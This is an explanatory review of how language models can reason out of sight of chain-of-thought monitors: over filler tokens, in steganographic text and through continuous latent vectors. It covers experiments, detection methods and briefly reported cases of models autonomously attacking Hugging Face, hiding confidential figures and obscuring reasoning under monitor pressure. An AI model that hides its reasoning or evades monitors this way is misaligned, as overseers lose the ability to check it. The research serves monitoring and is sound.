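# Filler tokens, steganographic text and continuous latent vectors: three ways a language model can reason out of sight

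## Where can a language model reason without showing it in the text?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It produces each token based on all the text before it. Many current models write out some working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they give an answer. The model can use this working as it continues, so the chain of thought often helps solve the problem, and a person who reads it can learn something about how the model reached its answer.

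AI companies use this to supervise their models. A monitor, typically an automated one, reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. Investigators use it after the fact as well. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

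A language model can reason in at least three ways that don't appear in its text, or don't appear in a form that a reader would recognise. It can compute at places in the sequence where the tokens carry no information about the task, such as a row of dots. It can encode its steps in text that appears to be about something else. Or its designers can let it pass a vector (a long list of numbers) from one step to the next without turning it into text. These may look equally uninformative to a reader, but they use different parts of the model, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

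### From text to the next token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. At each token's position in the sequence, a transformer replaces the token with a vector, called its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In the standard description, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each layer consists of an attention part followed by a small network called an MLP. Each part reads the current vector and adds its result to it. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. In DeepSeek V3, a large model with publicly available weights, the stream is a vector of 7,168 numbers and the stack has about 60 layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

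The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. Because no position reads from a later one, the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in the KV cache to save the time of computing them again. Through this cache, later positions can also access what earlier positions computed, whether or not it appears in the text.

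At the top of the stack, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities. This is the sampling step, and one whole run from embedding to scores is a forward pass. Sampling throws away a great deal. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so one choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector behind it takes up roughly 115,000 bits at 16 bits per number. (Much of that vector may be useless for the problem at hand, so the comparison gives the size of the two containers and says little about their contents.)

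A little notation makes the restriction on information flow easier to see. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds. Leaving out some details such as normalisation,

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + F_\ell\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

Each layer computes its output at a position from the outputs of the layer below, at that position and earlier ones. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the positions, but not down through the layers. Suppose a 60-layer model computes an intermediate result at layer 40. Layers 41 to 60 can use it at that position and, through the KV cache, at all later ones, but layers 1 to 40 cannot use it at any position, however long the sequence becomes.

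A model that has run out of layers can continue a computation by writing down its intermediate result as a token. The next position starts from that token's embedding, so the result is available from layer 1 and every layer can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on the claim that, in a transformer, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. They add that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the chain of thought. A model could in principle use its tokens with quite different meanings, but they expect that it won't by default because of what models learn from human text in training.

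The argument also assumes an ordinary transformer, and at least one leading model may not be one. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", or looped layers, in part of its model GPT-6 Astra. A looped model sends the vector at a position through some of the same layers again before it produces a token, so a later layer's result can return to an earlier layer without becoming text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loop in such a design runs along the model's depth, and that the model passes only what an ordinary transformer would between positions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

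Astra does unusually well when it may not write any reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time under this condition at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human working time. The same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The 15-to-40-minute estimate is loose because Astra nearly exhausted the test tasks, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the looping.

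### Parallel and serial computation

Some computations split into pieces that can run at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but with enough hardware they fit into three rounds of four, two and one. In other computations, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra hardware doesn't speed them up. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, capture this difference with circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. If a computation is drawn as a network of simple operations, its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. This equals the time the computation takes when every operation has its own processor.

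More token positions let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many serial steps it can do in one forward pass. A prompt of ten thousand tokens therefore allows a lot of parallel computation without making the pass any deeper. Each time the model writes a token and reads it back, it runs through all the layers again, so a chain of thought adds serial steps for as long as it continues.

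If a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79? This small serial problem comes from a set of test questions in Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), *Reading Between the Dots*, with the variable names shortened. The obvious method goes 51, 102, 81, 243, 164, and each step needs the result of the one before. A solver who first combines the two formulas into 6a − 142 needs only two operations to get 306 − 142 = 164. So the number of serial steps depends on the method as well as the problem, and it is often hard to prove that no shorter method exists. The value to follow is b = 81, which the question doesn't state but the obvious method needs.

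### One problem worked four ways

**With written steps**, the model writes b = 2 × 51 − 21 = 81, then 3 × 81 − 79 = 164. Once 81 appears in the text (assuming it is a single token), the next position begins from the embedding of 81, so the model can use all its layers again for the second half of the problem. Brauer and colleagues observed this in DeepSeek V3 with the logit lens, a method that shows which tokens a vector from a middle layer would make most likely. Each intermediate value showed up just before the position where the model wrote it out.

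In this case, the model may not write any working, but 25 dots stand between the question and the answer. The dots are filler tokens. They contain no information about a or b, and the same 25 dots could be used for any other question. But the model still runs all its layers at each dot. Attention at those positions can retrieve the 51 and the formula from the question, the layers can compute 81 in the residual stream there, and the answer position can read it through the KV cache. The dots can't bring the 81 back to layer 1, because the token that enters layer 1 at the next position is another dot.

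When DeepSeek V3 was given dots as filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as without filler, with operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, but they were spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues interpret this as the model's ordinary single pass spread across the available positions, which looked less like a written derivation. This is a visual comparison on one task, so it doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms with filler and in a written derivation. Filler still raised accuracy on these problems considerably, even though it added positions and no layers.

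**With text on another subject.** As a schematic example, suppose a model is writing a paragraph about caring for ferns and has a convention for encoding numbers in its free choices of wording. It works out 81 and encodes it in a sentence or two about watering, which a reader who doesn't know the convention would read only as advice about ferns. At later positions, the model recovers the 81 from those sentences, goes on to 243 and 164, and gives the answer.

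In steganographic text, the 81 does pass through sampled tokens. It comes back in at the first layer, just as it does with written steps, but the layers must do extra work to recover it from the wording. This recovery is essential. If the model had already reached 164 internally and put 81 into the fern paragraph as an afterthought, the hidden number would have contributed nothing to the answer.

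**With a vector fed back.** In the last version, nobody samples a token between the steps. An ordinary model turns its final vector $x_i^{(L)}$ (where $L$ is the number of layers) into a token and begins the next position with that token's embedding. A model with continuous latent reasoning begins the next position with the vector itself:

$$x_{i+1}^{(0)} = x_i^{(L)}.$$

Hao and colleagues proposed this design in 2024, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it. If the first pass ends with a vector that represents 81, the second pass can start from that vector at layer 1, and the only text that appears is the answer, 164. The design allows the vector to carry 81, but whether a trained model uses it that way needs to be tested.

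Developers have practical reasons to build models that reason in continuous vectors. A vector can carry more information than a token. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also points out that training can send its error signal directly back through a chain of vectors, whereas in a standard transformer the choice of a token breaks that chain.

### What separates the three kinds

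To sort these cases, we need to know only what carries the intermediate result to where the model uses it and whether the sampled text contains that result.

In *filler-token reasoning*, the residual stream and the KV cache at the filler positions carry it, and the text doesn't contain it. Someone with the whole transcript and unlimited time could not recover 81 from the dots. (They could of course solve the problem themselves, but that goes for any problem.)

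*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines *steganographic reasoning* as working through one problem in text that reads as if it were about a different one. The sampled text contains the result, but an outsider would take it for something else. The paper distinguishes this from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a value it already has, such as a number given in the prompt, and computes nothing in the hidden format. It also distinguishes it from encoded reasoning, in which a model reasons step by step in a form that people can't read, such as invented shorthand, but doesn't try to make the text look innocuous. One test for whether a model uses a hidden trace is to corrupt a value in it and see whether the error carries through to the answer. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed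 steganographic reasoning in a production model.

In *continuous latent reasoning*, a vector carries the result from one step to the next. The model samples no text for those steps, so the result doesn't appear in the text. Filler tokens don't show the result either, but the two methods pass it along differently. The returned vector re-enters the model at the first layer, while a result held at a dot position can only move to later positions and higher layers.

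Usage varies widely elsewhere. Many writers call continuous latent reasoning "neuralese", but *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, notes that some people take that word to mean endless chains of vectors, while others think of an alien language written in ordinary tokens. The taxonomy uses "neuralese" only for the vectors. It also uses "encoded reasoning" more broadly than Schulz and colleagues do, to include steganography.

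### Unfaithful explanations

A chain of thought can also mislead in a more familiar way, by giving the wrong reasons for an answer. Suppose the prompt for the problem above contains the note "the answer is 164". The model takes its answer from the note, writes a correct derivation through 81 and 243, and never mentions the note. This explanation is unfaithful because the answer didn't depend on 81, even though the number appears in the text. But copying from a note takes hardly any reasoning, hidden or visible.

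Researchers have repeatedly found that a chain of thought can omit what drove the answer. In their review of the evidence, Brauer and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to the examples in a prompt and got plausible chains of thought that didn't mention them. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had relied on, with disclosure rates often below 20% in some settings and substantially higher in others. These results don't show that the model carried out a multi-step computation somewhere else, which all three kinds of hidden reasoning require. Both problems can occur together, for instance if a model computes over filler tokens and then writes a false account of its method, but each needs separate evidence.

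For the example problem, the cases compare as follows.

| How the model works | What carries b = 81 | What a reader sees | Is 81 in the sampled text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Sampled tokens | A derivation | Yes, openly |
| Filler tokens | Residual stream and KV cache at the filler positions | Dots, then an answer | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Sampled tokens, under a hidden convention | Text on another subject, then an answer | Yes, in disguise |
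| Continuous latent reasoning | A vector fed back as the next input | An answer, with no text for the steps before it | No |

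## What can a model compute over tokens that say nothing?

If only dots stand between a question and its answer, the model has to keep any intermediate result in the residual stream and the KV cache at the dots' positions. The architecture allows this, and researchers have found that some large models gain from filler without being trained to use it. Earlier results had suggested that ordinary language models did not. Tests in 2023 found no gain from filler, and in 2024 a small model learned to use dots only under training designed for the purpose. Researchers have also looked inside open-weight models to see what happens at the filler positions.

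### Early tests and pause tokens

A chain of thought might help a model for a reason that has nothing to do with its content, namely that it puts more positions before the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the written reasoning with a string of "..." tokens, ranging from none at all up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for that question in 100 attempts. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, and on some it fell slightly as the strings grew. They concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain why a chain of thought helps. (They also reworded chains of thought, to test for information hidden in the phrasing.)

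Most of these questions gave filler little chance to help, though, because even a written chain of thought added less than five percentage points on seven of the eight sets. The eighth set, AQuA, is more informative. Written reasoning raised accuracy on its algebra word problems from 28% to 43%, but filler again made no difference.

Perhaps models couldn't use the extra positions because nothing in their training had taught them to. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to teach them by adding a filler token, called a pause token, to the vocabulary. They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random places, amounting to 10% of each sequence, and didn't train the models to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models separately on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and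 the answer.

The larger model did better on eight of the nine tasks than a model that had never seen a pause. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the model must extract an answer from a passage, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues introduced pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and some other results got worse. Plain periods did not help the standard model, which is consistent with what Lanham and colleagues found.

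Most of the improvement from pretraining with pauses seems to come from what the model computes at the pauses, rather than from the pretraining making the model better even without them. When Goyal and colleagues left the pauses out after pretraining with them, the model showed clear gains on only two tasks.

They explain this in terms of width. A model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $K$ tokens computes $K$ vectors in each layer before it answers. With $M$ pauses it computes $K + M$ vectors per layer, still in $L$ layers. They also proved that a two-layer transformer whose attention part has enough parameters can do some tasks only with pause tokens. These tasks consist of more independent computations than there are input tokens. Without pauses, the model has the parameters it needs but too few positions at which to apply them. This may be why the larger of their two models gained more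 from pauses, although two models are weak evidence. More pauses didn't always help. On GSM8K, 10 worked best, and with 50 the accuracy fell back to that of the standard model.

### Checking triples in parallel

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem that a small transformer could solve with dots and couldn't solve without them. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of short numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero. The addition goes digit by digit and drops the carry, so 73 + 27 makes 90. Formally, for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $d$ digits each, the answer is True if

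$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

in every digit for some three different positions $i$, $j$ and $k$.

For the inputs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is True because the last three add up to 00. With four inputs there are only four triples to check, but with 12 there are 220. A layer of attention relates positions to each other in pairs, so triples are awkward for a model with few layers that has to answer at once.

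Dots let the model split the work by pairs. At each dot, the model attends to two of the inputs and adds them. In the next layer, at the same dot, it attends to all the inputs and checks whether any of them brings the sum to 00. The answer position then attends to all the dots and looks for a match. The example has six pairs, with the sums 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The pair 10 + 73 = 83 gives a match because adding 27 brings the sum to 00, and 27 is in the list. The pair 01 + 10 = 11 gives none, since only 99 would bring it to 00 and 99 isn't in the list. The model can check each pair without the result of any other, so a longer list takes more dots but no more layers.

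Pfau and colleagues trained a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples of this task. For lists of 6 three-digit inputs, it learned the task with or without dots. For lists of 12, it reached 100% with dots but stayed at 66% without them, close to chance, despite training for five times as long.

They also checked that the model was using the dots. They retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model and gave that layer fewer dots to read from. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. This is roughly what the method above would predict, because there were about $n^2$ dots and only about $n^2/2$ pairs. On an easier version of the task that a model can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy.

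In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but all the digits were shifted by an amount given only in the last token of the input, so the model could do very little before the end of the question. It scored 79% when it answered immediately, 94% when the input was repeated with dots in between, and 95% with written steps.

The training mattered as much as the task. Half of the training sequences had dots, and the other half had a written chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. The written half gave the model feedback on each pair, so it could learn the method there and apply it when dots replaced the sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained a model on sequences with dots only, it got stuck at about 71% on lists of 14 in all three runs, no better than without dots. The only feedback in that setting is one True or False at the end, which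 doesn't show the model what to compute at each dot.

Training on more natural written reasoning didn't teach models to use filler either. In another experiment, the chain of thought first looked for triples whose first digits add up to zero, then checked their other digits, as a person might. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the model can't do the steps in parallel at different dots. Eight of nine models trained this way failed to use dots, and the ninth hardly needed them. Pfau and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that language models of the time would benefit from filler, since most human reasoning in their training data also proceeds in dependent steps. They expected the ability to emerge if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and examples of parallel solutions.

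Filler tokens don't increase the number of serial steps a transformer can compute. With a moderate number of them, it is still limited to TC0, a class of highly parallel problems, and the gain Pfau and colleagues found is within that class.

### Large models gain without special training

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that recent models do gain from filler, although nobody had trained them to use it. Without a chain of thought, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on competition mathematics, and 51% when it had filler before its answer. On questions that need three facts in a row, 300 counting tokens (1 2 3 and so on) raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%. Size, training data and training methods have all changed since the 2023 models, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

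Gemini and Claude are closed models, so outsiders can measure their accuracy but can't see their internal states. Brauer and colleagues therefore turned to two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four families of questions, each with an intermediate value that they could name in advance:

- One-fact addition, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- Two-fact addition, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon.
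- Letter position, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- Systems of equations, like the problem with a, b and 3b − 79 above. These have nonsense variable names and some extra variables that play no part in the answer.

Before using a fact in the one-fact questions, they checked that the model could usually recall it on its own, so a wrong answer would seldom mean that the model didn't know the fact. Each prompt contained five worked examples with the same filler, followed by the question, the filler and the word "Answer". The table gives accuracy without filler and with a filler that worked well.

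| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

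Accuracy on the systems of equations roughly doubled for both models, but their scores aren't directly comparable because Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller constants. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 gained at most three points overall, even though counting filler changed its answers from wrong to right on 135 of 1,500 examples (9%). Filler must therefore also have changed a fair number of answers from right to wrong.

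Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters, accuracy on one-fact addition levelled off about 10 points lower. They suggest that the filler's content matters little as long as the sequence doesn't disturb the model. More filler helped up to a point. On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 did best with roughly 100 to 500 filler items, and with very long filler the gains flattened and then shrank.

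Filler placed before the question gave no gain. We would expect this if the model works on the question at the filler positions, because a position can't read anything that comes after it. If filler only made the model more careful, or if longer prompts helped in general, its placement should matter less.

In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the filler into the prompt. A model that can use only filler supplied by others is less of a concern, so Brauer and colleagues also let a model write its own. They told Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained by its developer to reason in a chain of thought, not to reason in words. It wrote the right filler in 71% of 1,300 attempts. Most other attempts skipped the dots and answered immediately, and only 1% reasoned openly. Among correctly formatted attempts, accuracy on systems of equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8%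 with 25 counting tokens. The model had worked examples of what to write, so this test doesn't show that a model would come up with filler by itself.

### From the question through the dots to the answer

To find out where the improvement from filler comes from, Brauer and colleagues looked first at attention. At the answer position, 70–90% of DeepSeek V3's attention goes to the instructions and the worked examples, whether or not there is filler. Much of the rest shifts from the question to the filler when filler is added. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question gets only 3–4% at that layer, while ten dots get 13% and a hundred dots get 18%. The filler positions give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late dots give about a fifth of theirs to earlier dots. So the model seems to use the dots as a relay,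 reading the question at the dots and then reading the dots at the answer position.

The logit lens gives an idea of what the relay carries. In two-fact addition, the first number (74 for tungsten) shows up most strongly in the first few filler positions, and the second (6 for carbon) shows up later. Their sum, 80, appears in the last layers, just before the answer. With ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at layer 50, where it was the top number in 79% of the examples the model got right. The second was easiest to read at layer 51 (58%), and the sum at layer 59, at the answer position (88%). This order fits how a transformer works, since the model can add the two numbers only in a layer above those where it found them. The best position for reading the first number was the label "Filler:", which comes after the question and before the dots.

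When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still present at the filler positions, but the sum was missing. For DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the top two numbers in 21.7% of right answers and 2.0% of wrong ones, pooled over all filler positions. So on this task the model mostly fails at adding the two facts, not at recalling them. For capital cities, by contrast, the hidden name itself was harder to find in wrong answers, which suggests that the model sometimes never recalled the city.

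Neither attention nor the logit lens can show that the answer depends on what is stored at the dots. A model might keep a copy of a number there without using it, and transformers are also known to send spare attention to positions that carry no useful information. To test whether the answer depends on the stored contents, Brauer and colleagues swapped them between questions in DeepSeek V3. For example, one question might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107, and another for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128. They run both and copy only the keys and values at the filler positions from the Mozart question into the silicon question. If the model relies on what it stored at the dots, 128 should become a more likely answer to the silicon question.

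The swap moved the model toward the other question's answer. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, that answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of the pairs the model gave it outright. On systems of equations, where the model has to work out the hidden value and can't recall it, the rank went from 236 to 15 across 409 pairs. The model changed its answer in 35% of these pairs but gave the other question's answer in only 6%, so the swap disrupted the computation more often than it redirected it. The model can still read its own question in these tests, which may be one reason it rarely gives the other question's answer. The results establish that the contents of the dots affect the answer, but not how much of the computation the model does there.

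A finer version of the test used two-fact addition with 50 dots. Brauer and colleagues kept one of the two numbers the same in both questions and varied the other. When the first number varied, swapping all 53 filler positions (the label takes up a few) moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Swapping only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first number still moved it up by 65 places, while swapping the remaining 41 moved it by only 12. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. This is good evidence that the logit lens found values the model uses, at the positions where it uses them.

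### One pass spread over many positions

Based on 500 systems of equations in each condition, Brauer and colleagues describe what DeepSeek V3 does with 25 dots as its ordinary single pass spread over more positions. It may seem odd that the dots double the accuracy, since they add no layers and the whole chain from 51 to 164 still has to fit into one pass through the model.

A plausible explanation is that the model is limited by the number of positions it can work in, as well as by depth. Without filler, it has to find the right variables, ignore the irrelevant ones, do the arithmetic and prepare the answer using the same few vectors after the end of the question. With filler, it can spread this work across more positions, and the answer position can collect the results. The logit lens readings for two-fact addition are consistent with this. The two numbers show up only weakly at the answer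 position without filler, but each has its own stretch of positions with filler. Nobody has traced the circuit in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

### Recovering the hidden values

The researchers had to know which number they were looking for before they could draw the pictures described so far. Brauer and colleagues also built a method for someone who doesn't know the number. It needs the model's internal states, but no training and no examples with known answers.

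The method applies the logit lens to the upper half of the layers at every filler position, which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It then subtracts each token's average probability over many other questions of the same type, which removes tokens that are always prominent, such as those that belong to the prompt's format. It adds up the differences over all these layers and positions and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. A second language model, the judge, reads this list without seeing the question or the answer and guesses which number or name the first model was working with.

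Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of two judges, had the right value among its top two guesses for 82–94% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, depending on the task and the model. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be among those guesses. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question, it scored about 1%, so it wasn't just guessing typical values.

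The judge's score may partly reflect its own knowledge rather than what is in the hidden states. Without a judge, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases. The lowest figure was for two-fact addition on DeepSeek V3, which the judge raised to 82%. The lists for this task contain names of elements as well as numbers, and the judge can use one to interpret the other. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except the numbers, the judge's score fell to 36%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the names and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39%.

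They conclude that the judge selects from candidates in the list and doesn't produce the answer by itself. That is mostly fair, but a judge that still gets 39% when the numbers are removed must be working some of them out from the names, presumably using the fact that tungsten is element 74. Both the names and the numbers come from the model's hidden states, so this method still recovers what the model was working on, though it doesn't always read the number directly.

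The systems of equations are the cleanest test, because their nonsense names and random numbers give the judge no clues. The middle value (81 in the running example) was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, and the judge added almost nothing. The other steps were harder to recover. The top five numbers included the middle value in 95% of cases, the product after it in 86%, the final answer in 65% and the product before it in 42%. When the middle value wasn't in first place, the top number was usually a neighbouring step of the same calculation, so even the misses are some evidence of what the model was doing.

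These tasks suit the logit lens well because each has a hidden value that corresponds to a number or a name, and nobody had trained the models to conceal it. The lens can only show what resembles a token in the vocabulary, so it would miss computation in attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to words. A plan or an intention would also be much harder to find than the number 81. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to problems that break down cleanly into steps.

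### Which models and tasks benefit

The gains from filler vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on the arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on the multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% and 98.5% without filler, so these tasks leave little room to measure a gain in models at that level.

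The largest reported gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is probably the least reliable. The researchers couldn't force this model to answer immediately, and in about 90% of its outputs it wrote out some reasoning when it should have written only filler. They discarded these outputs, but the model may well have reasoned openly on the harder problems, which would make the remaining set easier. This bias can be large. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on the outputs left after the same kind of filtering, but 57.0% when the researchers prevented it from reasoning.

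Repeating the question improves answers without a chain of thought more dependably than adding filler does. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), stating the whole prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and harmed it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help. A repeated question isn't strictly filler, since its tokens carry information about the task. Unlike dots, it also lets the model process every word of the question again using the whole question. On the first reading, the model processes the early words without knowing the later ones. A gain from repetition is therefore weak evidence that a model can compute over empty tokens.

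The gain from real filler also may not always come from work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so the model couldn't read the question there. On multiplication without worked examples, counting filler had raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and with the block in place it was still 60.7%. In this case the model can't have been multiplying at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention or the positions of the other tokens.

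This doesn't overturn the results for DeepSeek V3, where the swaps show that the filler positions carry values specific to the question. The gain in Qwen3-235B was also much smaller. But it means that a rise in accuracy isn't enough to establish hidden reasoning, and outsiders can measure only accuracy in closed models. Comparing filler placed before and after the question offers a partial check. For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when it came after the question and by 1.6 points when it came before.

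Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten worked examples and no filler. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the filler was the names of animals or fruits, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. In Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that hurt most without worked examples helped most with five or ten. So dots, numbers and letters are interchangeable in the two models that Brauer and colleagues tested, but not in all other models.

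If some models can do this by accident, training might make them much better at it. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B and mostly failed. Under reinforcement learning, the model quickly began to use certain types of filler more than others, and it improved at the tasks themselves, but it gained no advantage from filler that lasted at test time. Training on examples didn't produce one either. Pfau and colleagues had similar difficulty when they trained on dots alone. However, Baherwani and colleagues' result comes from a single model, and other training methods might work.

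In their last experiment, Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and it multiplied as well as before on the even products. A reader could not tell from the filler that the model was checking whether the product was odd. This check is easy, though, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, which their last digits show. Two harder conditions depended on the remainder after division by 3 and by 7. Filler made no significant difference to either, and the model caught at most 10% of the cases.

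## Can a model reason inside text that appears to be about something else?

Disguised text, unlike filler, could carry a calculation beyond a single pass through the layers. A model able to use it this way might work through a long problem while a reader saw only text about an unrelated subject, such as advice about ferns.

Suppose the hidden task is to add 4, 7, 2 and 5 and find the remainder after dividing by 3. The running totals are 4, 11, 13 and 18, so the remainders are 1, 2, 1 and 0. To work this out inside an answer about something else, the model must encode each remainder in its choice of wording or formatting, then recover it from that text to add the next number. It must also still write a sensible answer.

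### Hidden messages and coded working

Most published demonstrations concern easier abilities than reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues adapted their definition of steganographic reasoning from Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They knew of no model that had been shown to meet that definition before their own experiments.

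*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) showed that reinforcement learning against a monitor can lead to steganographic messaging, in which a model hides values it already has. Frontier models can also hide such values. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model writes a conference recap and secretly includes confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the figures subtly, while the newer GPT-6 Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. Both models already had the figures, so the test did not require them to work anything out.

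The label is less clear for the result that Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) call steganographic in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They put pressure on the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and their models learned encodings that also worked for strings absent from training. This suggests that the models learned a method of encoding, which is more than a list of substitutions. But Schulz and colleagues classify the result as encoded reasoning. The models learned to avoid the words that a simple filter flagged, but a reader could still follow the reasoning, which didn't appear to be about anything else.

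Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training against a monitor taught a model to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised. They didn't show that the model used the obscured reasoning to compute anything.

### A gain without any hidden reasoning

Zolkowski and colleagues came closest to demonstrating the full ability in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to track a two-state variable through 3 to 12 updates and to encode the states in text on another subject. It gave the right final state 75.6% of the time with one encoding scheme and 75.5% with another, compared with 72.1% when it encoded nothing. They took this as an early sign of encoded reasoning.

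Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain on seven models of similar capability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the encoding instructions contained a fuller explanation of the hidden task than the baseline prompt. When they added this explanation to the baseline without asking for any encoding, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 points. Against the improved baseline, one of the two schemes no longer helped any model, while the other still helped two. In a larger rerun, the gains were 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano.

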